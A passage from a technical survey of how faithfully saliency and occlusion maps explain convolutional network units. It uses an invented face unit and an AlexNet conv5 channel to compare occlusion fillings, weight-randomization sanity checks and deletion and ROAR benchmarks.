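If a unit outputs the larger of two values, and each eye supplies a value of 5, hiding one eye doesn't change the output, so the occlusion map is blank at both eyes. If the unit instead outputs the smaller value, hiding either eye drops the activation from 5 to 0. The two drops add up to 10, so they can't be shares of an activation of 5.

Covering two places at a time would show whether one eye can substitute for the other, but 5,329 positions make about 14.2 million pairs. Covering named parts takes far fewer tests, because two eyes, a nose, a mouth and a hairline have only 32 combinations, including the one with nothing covered. But a person has to choose the parts, and the parts the network uses may not have names.

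Zhou and colleagues divided a photograph into segments and repeatedly removed the one that lowered the class score least, until the network misclassified what was left. When they used hand-labelled objects as the segments, the simplified bedroom pictures still contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For a face unit, the procedure could stop when the activation falls to half its original value. If the two eyes were interchangeable, it would remove one without lowering the activation and then keep the other. The final picture would correctly show that one eye is enough, but which eye remained would be arbitrary.

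Training may affect how easily features replace one another. When Crawford and colleagues masked increasing amounts of the face, networks with face-trained filters kept their accuracy longer than those with ImageNet filters. Perhaps the face-trained networks had more features to rely on, but this is a guess. The experiments removed scattered pixels and measured classification, so they couldn't show which features replaced which.

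### What activates a unit and what decides the class

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over three photographs. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activity of the layer 5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

| Photograph | The strongest channel responds to | The classification depends on |
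|---|---|---|
| A Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| A car | Text on the car | The wheel |
| A dog with people | The people's faces | The dog |

In the first photograph, hiding the Pomeranian's face reduced both the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In the third photograph, the most active channel in the layer picked out faces, but the correct class depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many channels. A map of a face unit can therefore be entirely faithful to the unit and still be a poor guide to why the network chose its answer.

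According to the CS231n lecture notes, covering the person on the left of the third photograph even raised the probability of the correct class, "dog". Class probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening the evidence for other classes can raise the probability of "dog" without changing the evidence for a dog. A conv5 unit's activation has no such constraint. If it rises when a patch hides part of the image, the hidden part may have been suppressing the unit, or the patch may resemble something the unit detects.

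Testing whether a classification depends on channel 151 requires changing the channel, for example by setting its activations to zero while leaving the photograph alone. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* (Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald, 2017) describes a comparable experiment on two monkeys, which used an injected drug to silence much of a small brain area rich in face-selective cells. The monkeys became about 11% worse at finding faces in cluttered scenes, but not significantly worse at finding bodies or shoes. Recording the cells' responses could not have shown that finding faces depends on activity in this area.

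Three photographs are enough to prove that a channel and a classifier can depend on different things, but not to show how often they do. Zeiler and Fergus also summed the channel's activity over all positions. In a photograph with several faces, hiding one leaves the activity from the others, so the drop may look small even if the unit over the hidden face has stopped responding. A map of a single unit avoids this problem.

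Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs looking at the camera. For each pair of dogs, they checked whether the activations in layer 5 changed in the same direction, up or down. The mismatch was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dogs. They take the lower mismatch for eyes and noses as a sign that the layer matches up corresponding parts of different faces. But random patches hide different things on different dogs, so they would cause less consistent changes in almost any network that responds to what is in the image. The result covers the whole layer and doesn't identify a unit that responds to eyes.

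### What should replace the covered part?

The invented face unit shows how much the replacement matters. Its activation is ReLU(2·max(0, c − e) + min(1, 2r) − 0.5), and the original portrait has cheek brightness c = 0.8, eye brightness e = 0.3 and lip redness r = 0.4. Suppose a patch covers only the eyes:

| Replacement for the eyes | Eye brightness | Activation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.3 | |
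| Black | 0 | 1.9 | +0.6 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Colour of the cheeks | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Narrow blur | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Wide blur | 0.675 | 0.55 | −0.75 |
| Another person's eyes | 0.35 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The measurements in every row are correct. Covering the eyes with a black patch raises the activation, which makes the eyes seem to lower it, because the unit responds to dark-on-light contrast and the patch adds more of it. An occlusion map therefore depends on the replacement colour, much as integrated gradients depend on the baseline.

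A patch also adds edges and corners. The network might respond to a dark square on a pale forehead as if it were a third eye. More generally, few training photographs show people with grey squares on their faces. Such pictures are off-distribution, or unlike the training images, so the network's behaviour on them may reveal little about how it processes ordinary portraits. In the breast-scan experiments of Poolpol and colleagues, the gap between the best map and a random order depended heavily on how they removed the pixels, which is a reason to take this problem seriously.

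An occlusion map is faithful as a record of how grey squares change the unit's activation, since the network computes those activations from the covered photographs. The objection applies when someone uses the map to draw a conclusion about natural faces. A simple check is to put the same patch on a plain stretch of cheek, at the same distance from the centre of the unit's field as the eye. If covering the cheek lowers the activation as much as covering the eye, the patch itself is probably responsible for much of the drop.

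Zhou and colleagues filled their patches with random pixel values, which avoids choosing one colour, but the resulting speckle is just as unnatural as a solid patch. Retraining the network on covered photographs would make such images familiar to it, but would also change the unit being studied.

Replacing a patch with a blurred copy of itself avoids hard edges. The blur removes fine detail and keeps the average colour, but a face unit may respond to what the blur keeps. In the table, the narrow blur mixes eye pixels only with other eye pixels, so the eyes stay dark and nothing changes. The wide blur mixes one part eye with three parts cheek, which removes most of the contrast. If a map made by blurring is blank over the eyes, the unit may ignore them, or it may respond to them as dark smudges.

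Inpainting programs fill a hole with content that fits the surroundings, and the result can look completely natural. But where an eye belongs, the content that fits is another eye. The activation then hardly changes, as in the last row of the table, so eyes look unimportant on the map. The result does show how much this particular eye matters compared with a typical one. Testing the neuron's response to a face without that eye would require filling the hole with skin, but natural faces have eyes, so the image would be off-distribution again.

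Swapping parts between photographs has the same limitation, but it suits questions about variation, such as whether a unit prefers one kind of eye to another. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports recordings from 208 face-selective cells in an experiment that swapped parts between realistic pictures of macaques.

### A direct test of darker eyes and rosier lips

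The claim that darker eyes and rosier lips would raise the activation is about small changes in colour, so testing it doesn't require removing the eyes or lips. These colours already vary from one photograph to another. A test on a unit of channel 151 could go as follows.

An experimenter could start with 100 portraits that activate the channel, including some that activate it only moderately, because the images with the highest activations may already have very dark eyes or very red lips. In each portrait, they would choose the position where the channel responds most strongly and use that unit throughout. They would compute its gradient before making any edits.

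The next step is to outline the eyes, the lips and four control regions, such as patches of cheek, forehead, hair and background. Each control should have as many pixels as the eyes or the lips and lie about as far from the centre of the unit's field. Otherwise, a difference between regions might come only from their size or position.

The next step is to edit one region at a time. The edits raise or lower the brightness of the eyes and two of the controls by 1, 5, 10 and 20 levels on the 256-level scale. They change the redness of the lips and the other two controls by the same amounts. Adding red also brightens a region, so the edit should compensate. With the usual formula for perceived brightness, adding 10 levels of red and removing 5 of green leaves the brightness almost unchanged. Each change should fade out at the border of its region so that it doesn't draw a new outline around the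 eyes.

The last step is to compare the change in activation with the change that the gradient predicts. With six regions and eight amounts, the 100 portraits need 4,800 edited runs and 100 unedited ones. That is fewer runs than one occlusion map needs with the settings of Zhou and colleagues.

For the invented unit and the same portrait, the results would look like this:

| Edit | Predicted change | Measured change |
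|---|---|---|
| Eyes darker by 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Eyes darker by 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Eyes brighter by 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Lips redder by 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Lips redder by 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Eyes and cheeks both darker by 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction for darker eyes holds until they are completely black. The prediction for redder lips fails beyond 0.1, where the lips saturate. A table like this shows how small a change must be for the prediction to hold, which the gradient alone can't show. The last row also distinguishes a response to dark eyes from a response to contrast.

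The controls help answer two separate questions. If the gradient is faithful, its predictions should be right for the background and hair as well as the eyes. If the eyes are special to the unit, darkening them should have a larger effect than darkening a control region by the same amount. The gradient could be faithful even if the eyes aren't special, for example if darkening any part of the face raised the activation equally and the gradient predicted this.

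The predicted direction can differ between portraits, so each prediction should be scored against the result for its own portrait. If the predictions were no better than coin tosses, more than 60 out of 100 would be correct less than 2% of the time. This score does not test the broader claim that darkening the eyes usually raises the activation. The gradient could predict the direction correctly for every portrait even if the activation rose for half of them and fell for the rest.

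The same runs record the other 255 channels of conv5 with almost no extra computation. If darker eyes raise the activations of 100 of them, the effect is real but does little to explain how channel 151 differs from the rest.

### Mosaic faces for monkeys and networks

In *What Makes a Cell Face Selective?*, Ohayon, Freiwald and Tsao (2012) showed macaques a collage of face-like regions, changed the brightness of each region at random, and recorded from face-selective cells in the animals' brains. In half of the cells, the activity ranged from no response to a stronger response than a real face produced, depending on the combination of brightnesses. The responses depended mostly on which of two regions was brighter, for example that the nose was brighter than the left eye. These preferences were largely consistent across cells. Sadagopan and colleagues, who silenced the same brain area, report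 that these cells are also sensitive to a bright forehead above a darker eye.

So darker eyes would raise the response of many of these cells, as long as the nose and forehead don't darken too. A network might have learned the same contrasts, since they are common in photographs of faces.

In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) checked this by repeating the experiment on artificial networks. Their main network had AlexNet's architecture but was trained to tell 2,622 people apart. They called a unit face-selective if its average response to 50 faces was at least twice its average response to 50 objects. They then showed the network 432 mosaic faces, each with 11 parts in different shades of grey. For each of the 55 pairs of parts, they compared a unit's average response when the first part was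 brighter with its average response when the second was brighter.

In all the reported layers, including layer 5, most units preferred contrasts that involve the forehead. Their preferences resembled those of the macaque cells no more than random patterns did. The forehead is the largest part of the mosaic, so changing its shade alters the most pixels. A large area with a weak gradient can affect a unit more than two small eyes with a strong gradient.

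The result doesn't rule out an effect of darker eyes, because two of the ten pairs that include the forehead compare it with an eye. It also comes from a network trained on faces, whereas channel 151 belongs to one trained on ImageNet. Raman and Hosoya also tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and again no single layer matched this group of macaque cells in all the properties they tested. The mosaics are unlike the images either network was trained on.

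They also varied faces more realistically, generating 2,000 that differed in shape, such as the positions of the features, and in appearance, which is the shading that remains after aligning those features. They scored each unit from −1 (responds only to appearance) to +1 (responds only to shape). Layer 5 of the face-trained network averaged −0.15, while cells in the macaque area averaged +0.29. This gives some reason to expect that changes in shading matter to face units at that depth, although the result isn't specific to the eyes.

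Neither mosaic experiment compared its results with a gradient. Each averaged over many arrangements of the other parts, so the preferences describe a unit's general behaviour, while a gradient describes its response near one photograph. The mosaics were also grey, so they can't show whether rosier lips raise the response. At least some macaque face cells don't need lip colour to respond selectively to faces. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* selected 173 cells that responded at least twice as strongly to greyscale pictures of faces as to greyscale pictures of bodies and fruit.

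## Do the maps change when the network's weights are scrambled?

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned, including its face detector, so a saliency map that looks the same afterwards can't have been explaining what the network learned about faces. In the best-known version of this test, gradient maps change clearly but guided backpropagation maps hardly change. However, part of that difference comes from how researchers scrambled the weights and compared the maps.

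In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the test because researchers often judged saliency methods by how good the pictures looked. Their extreme example of a useless method is an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It draws a convincing outline of a face, but the outline is the same for every network.

### Random weights

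The main version of the test randomizes the network's weights from the top layer down. Researchers first make a map with the trained network. They then give random weights to the top layer, which produces the class scores, and make a new map of the same photograph. They repeat this with each layer below until no trained weights remain. In separate runs, Adebayo and colleagues randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained.

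They scrambled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They also used small networks, with and without convolutions, for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. Four measures compared the maps before and after:

- the rank correlation of the absolute values, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance
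- the rank correlation of the signed values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, contrasts and patterns of small patches
- the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps

When they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

Scrambling the weights clearly changed the gradient maps. It also changed the maps from Grad-CAM, a method that adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient for the class score. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same no matter which layers were random, and so did maps that combine guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Another example used a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from a completely random network's.

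For integrated gradients and the product of gradient and pixel value, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of scrambling, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the photograph, so even if the gradient is pure noise, the product is a noisy copy of the photograph. In MNIST, where the background is zero, only the digit can show up.

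The invented face unit shows how ignoring signs can hide a change. For the original portrait, its gradients before the final ReLU are +2 for the cheeks, −2 for the eyes and +2 for the lips. If scrambling changes the weight of the contrast term from 2 to −2, the gradients become −2, +2 and +2. Darker eyes now lower the sum instead of raising it, but all three absolute values are still 2. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) cites a reply in which Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly make this point about integrated gradients, which fail the test with absolute values and pass it with signed ones.

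### Random labels

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They then trained networks until these gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. A network can do this only by memorizing the pictures, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. A map that explains how a network uses a digit's shape to name it should therefore look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

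The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still had positive scores over most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and from the product of gradient and value, the signs changed but the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for one from a properly trained network.

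These networks and pictures are small, and the backgrounds are plain. The results are therefore weaker evidence about photographs than those from Inception v3.

### How much do the maps resemble an edge detector?

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector and found some of them strikingly similar. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants matched most closely, and they also changed least when the weights were scrambled. Guided backpropagation also produced much the same map for a photograph after the researchers removed everything but the edges.

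They explain the resemblance with a very small network. It runs one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds into at most nine units, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In a smooth area, a pixel's units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, some are active and others aren't, so the gradient changes and the edge appears on the map.

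So even a correct gradient map can look like a drawing of edges. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the maps resembled an edge detector only somewhat, and that the remaining differences could reflect the network. The objection is fair, since visual resemblance is weak evidence either way. Scrambling is more informative because the photograph and its edges stay the same while the network changes.

### A digit with nothing around it

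The test pictures may partly explain the results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit, so even an untrained network may respond to the digit's strokes. The correct map for a trained network also marks the strokes, and the two maps then agree even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs can have the same problem, because many show a single object in the centre.

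In statistical terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both the trained weights and the test pictures. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks:

difference for picture x = Σₜ P(task t | x) × [map from a network trained on t − map from a random network]

The original test includes only the usual task. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a good map should look different from a random network's:

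- A network had to recognize whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Some digits had a rectangle or a circle added. One network had to identify the added shape and another the digit.
- Each picture combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet-18 classifier reached about 77% accuracy on this task.

In all three cases, both the gradient and the guided backpropagation maps differed visibly between trained and random networks. For the espresso and the baboon, a random network's maps marked both photographs, while the trained network's maps marked only the espresso. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on what a network has learned, at least when the task forces the network to ignore part of the picture. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, so it doesn't show how strong the dependence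 is. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish the two methods, because both can pass it.

A portrait is a poor test picture for the same reason that an MNIST digit is. A better one would be a photograph of a face next to something equally detailed, such as a clock, with both inside the unit's receptive field.

### What random top layers leave in place

When the weights are scrambled from the top layer down, the lower layers stay trained until the final steps. If these lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can make the output depend on the lake, whatever its weights. A faithful map therefore leaves the lake blank before and after scrambling. When Binder and colleagues randomized the layers of VGG-16 above layer 12, the LRP maps still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and left water and grass unmarked.

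Strong activations also tend to remain influential after the weights are scrambled. Binder and colleagues prove this for a unit whose random weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose the unit has two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. So if the edges of a face strongly activate a trained layer, they will probably also dominate the random layers above it.

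Some networks have skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal around a layer and add it back afterwards. Randomizing the layer doesn't affect the copy. In a ResNet-34 classifier, the class scores before and after randomizing such a layer were clearly correlated, so faithful maps should have stayed similar too. AlexNet has no skip connections, so this problem doesn't affect channel 151.

These arguments explain why a faithful map might change only a little while some trained layers remain. They are less useful for explaining why guided backpropagation still reproduced the tabby cat in Nie and colleagues' experiment with a completely random network.

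### Similarity scores that favour noise

All four similarity measures are close to zero when one of the maps is noise. A method that produces nothing but noise therefore gets the best possible result. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. Suppose a method's maps have a variance of 1, and their covariance before and after scrambling is 0.5. The factor is then about 0.5. If another method produces the same maps plus independent noise with a variance of 1, the covariance is still 0.5 but both variances are 2, so the factor drops to about 0.25. The noisier method seems to depend more on the weights, although the only difference is the noise. Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and mean squared error have the same flaw.

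Gradient maps are speckled, so the flaw may have improved their results. The speckles may still reflect real sensitivity to single pixels, but we can't tell from a low similarity score.

Binder and colleagues looked for such flaws because of a conflict with occlusion tests. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, and replaced the 30 regions that each map scored highest with blurred copies. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the class score considerably more than blurring those chosen by the gradient, gradient times value or integrated gradients. This is good evidence that guided backpropagation finds regions that matter to a classifier. But a method that only outlined the main object might also do well, because blurring removes detail from that object.

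Binder and colleagues recommend using the scrambling test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the test. One revision averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, and then compares the averaged maps. This made gradient maps look less sensitive to the weights and barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of it.

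The other revision doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, which is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The score is

(entropy after scrambling − entropy before) / entropy before

A map of a random network should contain less information, so its entropy should rise. When methods were scored by this rise, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. But this score can also miss a complete change in the map. If a map highlights an eye before scrambling and an equally large piece of wall afterwards, with the same values, the entropy stays the same and the score is zero. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of LRP scored slightly below a control method that outputs random values.

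Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests, with 1 as a perfect score. On VGG-16 and ImageNet, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.65, depending on the group of methods compared. The revisions were at best a modest improvement, with the averaging version scoring between 0.53 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.65.

Changing the order of scrambling made a bigger difference. Randomizing only the top layer or only the bottom layer reduced the classifiers' accuracy to chance. But starting from the bottom changed the maps more for every method, including guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, whose maps had seemed almost unaffected when scrambling started from the top.

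Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested passes the yes-or-no version of the scrambling test. The original claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights was therefore too strong, and the evidence no longer supports ranking gradients above it in general. The warning about judging maps by eye has held up much better, because a random network can still produce a convincing picture.

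Recent papers use the test more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as only a complementary check, citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Playing the network backward* drops SSIM because of the same criticism and compares maps after randomizing the whole network. But it keeps the rank correlation of absolute values, which also gives noisy maps better scores and ignores signs.

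The result can still depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer that produces its own map along with its classification. After full randomization, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that it had barely changed. Yet the overlap between the top tenth of patches in the two maps was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity regardless of which patches they highlight.

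*FedXCrop* (2026) reports rank correlations for a network that recognizes crop diseases, based on 40 pictures from four apple classes:

| Randomized layers, from the top | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier and last five blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map reflects simple image structure rather than what the classifier learned. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also observes that in Adebayo and colleagues' pictures, SmoothGrad turns into a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. The paper's conclusion may be right, but SmoothGrad's high correlations come from the steps in which most of the network was still trained, and a faithful map might also have changed little in those steps.

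### Scrambling the layers below a face unit

Most of these results concern class scores, but channel 151 is in conv5, and the three layers above it can't affect its activation. Randomizing those layers should therefore leave a faithful map of the channel unchanged, which the usual test would wrongly count as a failure. Hedström and colleagues saw the same effect with LRP maps of an intermediate layer, which changed when they randomized the network's bottom layer but not when they randomized the top one.

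A version for a unit of channel 151 would have different expectations at each step:

| Weights to randomize | A faithful map should |
|---|---|
| Layers above conv5 | Stay identical |
| The unit's own incoming weights | Change, but still ignore whatever conv4 ignores |
| conv1 | Change |
| conv1 to conv5 | Change, except for the area it covers |

Quantus, a software package for testing saliency maps, can scramble a network's weights from the top layer down, from the bottom layer up, or one layer at a time, according to *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025). An experimenter would need to start at conv5 instead of at the class scores.

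Random weights may leave the unit inactive, so the experimenter should take the gradient of the unit's value before its ReLU. The random weights should vary about as much as the trained ones in the same layer, so that activations don't become much smaller or larger. Repeating the test with, say, 20 sets of random weights would show how much the result depends on the particular weights drawn.

The receptive field can also make unrelated maps look similar. A conv5 unit's field covers 163 by 163 pixels, about 52% of AlexNet's input image. The unit's gradient is zero at the other 48% of pixels, whether the weights are trained or random. If two maps have unrelated values inside the field, comparing their absolute values over the whole image still gives a rank correlation of about 0.85 because of the shared zeros. With signed values, the correlation is about zero. The comparison should therefore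 use signed values and only the pixels inside the field.

An experimenter would also have to change Grad-CAM, applying it to conv4 or an earlier layer. At conv5, it would just return channel 151's own grid of activations, because the unit's gradient is zero for every other channel in that layer.

The test that retrains the network on random labels is harder to adapt to a single neuron. Channel numbers have no fixed meaning, so channel 151 of the retrained network has no particular connection to the original channel 151. The retrained network may not have a face detector to compare with the original.

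A better second test is to swap the unit, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, and compare its map with those of the other 255 channels at the same position. This is like randomizing the unit's incoming weights, except that the replacement weights are learned. The network stays fully trained, which avoids Binder and colleagues' objection that a scrambled network is unlike any that people use. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) describes the equivalent test for class scores, which correlates the predicted class's map with that of another class chosen at random.

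Different channels can correctly have similar maps, since several may respond to eyes or skin. The experimenter could make several edits to the portrait and record which channels react most like channel 151. Those channels should have the most similar maps. If a channel that reacts quite differently has an equally similar map, the map shows little about channel 151 in particular. The convergence that Sixt and colleagues measured suggests that guided backpropagation has this problem.

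### Why a map can pass and still be wrong

If scrambling the weights reverses the effect of darker eyes, a method that gives the same map for the original unit and the scrambled one must be wrong about at least one of them. A faithful method must therefore pass this test, but only when scrambling changes the behaviour that the map describes.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both of the original tests necessary but not sufficient, and it is easy to construct unfaithful maps that pass the scrambling test. Reversing every sign in a gradient map leaves the rank correlations before and after scrambling unchanged, so the reversed map passes whenever the gradient map does. Yet it would wrongly show that paler eyes and less red lips raise the activation. A program could also use the weights as the starting point for a random number generator and fill the map with noise. Changing any weight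 would then change the whole map, even though the map contains no information about the face.

Both maps pass because the test checks only whether a map depends on the weights, not whether it does so correctly. A stricter test would also check the map's predictions in the scrambled network. After randomizing the unit's incoming weights, an experimenter could compute a new gradient, darken the eyes slightly and measure how the unit's activation changes. A correct gradient would predict that change as accurately as it does for the trained unit, while the reversed map would predict the wrong direction for both the trained and scrambled units.

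## Do the maps find the pixels known to matter?

A map can depend on a network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. To check, researchers either remove the marked pixels and measure the effect, or build a test case where they already know which pixels matter. Many maps mark roughly the right region but don't reliably show how much each part of it matters. The best method varies with the network and the scoring rule. Nearly all the evidence concerns class scores.

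### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores. For the deletion score, a program replaces pixels with a constant colour, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a low score is better because it means the probability fell early. For the insertion score, the program starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a high score is better.

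They wanted scores that don't rely on human judgement, because a map scored against a hand-drawn box around a car would lose points for correctly marking the road beneath the car.

The two scores use different fillings because each filling has a drawback. A classifier may mistake an oval patch of pixels added to a plain canvas for a balloon. Blurring avoids such sharp outlines but works badly for deletion, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained.

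The choice of filling can also determine which map scores better. The invented face unit has activation ReLU(2·max(0, c − e) + min(1, 2r) − 0.5), and the portrait has c = 0.8, e = 0.3 and r = 0.4. One map ranks the cheeks first, then the lips, then the eyes, and another reverses that order. Filling with "plain skin" sets brightness to 0.8 and lip redness to 0.

| Filling | Order of removal | Activation at the start and after each removal | Deletion score |
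|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Cheeks, lips, eyes | 1.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.32 |
| Black | Eyes, lips, cheeks | 1.3, 1.9, 1.1, 0 | 1.22 |
| Plain skin | Cheeks, lips, eyes | 1.3, 1.3, 0.5, 0 | 0.82 |
| Plain skin | Eyes, lips, cheeks | 1.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.32 |

The map that starts with the cheeks wins with black, and the map that starts with the eyes wins with plain skin.

Both scores use only the order of the pixels. Doubling every value in a map changes neither score, so the scores can't check whether a map correctly shows how much redder lips would raise an activation. A method can also optimize the ranking directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a program to produce maps this way, and adds other tests to show that its good results aren't just a product of that training goal.

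### Retraining the network after removal

Photographs with missing pixels are unlike those the network was trained on, so its score may fall because the input is strange rather than because something important is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for classification.

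Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has three steps:

1. Make a map for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

A better map should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. Without retraining, performance soon fell even under the worst possible ranking, which removed the informative inputs last. With retraining, performance under that ranking correctly held until all 12 uninformative inputs, 75% of the total, were gone.

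The main experiments used ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They covered 18 ways of making a map and five training runs for each setting. Together with a reverse test that kept the top pixels, this took 2,700 trained networks. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels:

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
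|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, and on Birdsnap it left the accuracy at 65.02%, almost as high as with no pixels removed. Like SmoothGrad, the methods in the last two rows start from the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the photograph, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance instead of the mean. Both did much better than the random ranking.

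Part of the failure comes from how the test ranks signed maps. It removes the pixels with the largest positive values first and those with strongly negative values last. If darker eyes would raise a face unit's activation, the gradient at the eyes is negative, so the test would remove the eyes last. Squaring the values without any averaging moved all three basic methods slightly ahead of random. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence that signed gradient maps are inaccurate.

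The methods rank differently in the reverse test. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels on ImageNet, accuracy was 71.03% with guided backpropagation and 70.38% with integrated gradients, compared with 63.60% for random pixels and 53.38% for VarGrad. They consider this a weaker test because most methods score close together. Still, it suggests that the basic methods find informative pixels but leave plenty of information in the rest. VarGrad tends to mark whole objects, so removing the pixels it marks lowers accuracy more.

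The main objection to ROAR is that a retrained network is a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the map may be wrong, or other pixels may carry the same information. Suppose a network recognizes people only by their eyes, and a map correctly marks the eyes. A network retrained on portraits without eyes can learn to use the mouth instead, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Poolpol and colleagues point out that faithfulness concerns the learned model, whereas ROAR measures how well a new model can still do the task. The objection is decisive for channel 151, because the same channel in a retrained network would probably detect something else.

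ROAR also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) improved its own method's ROAR score on CIFAR-10 just by smoothing the maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and its successor, ROAD. Blurring a map groups the removed pixels into solid patches, which a retrained network can't fill in from neighbouring pixels as easily as scattered dots. It can therefore raise the score without adding any information about the network.

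### Filling the holes less visibly

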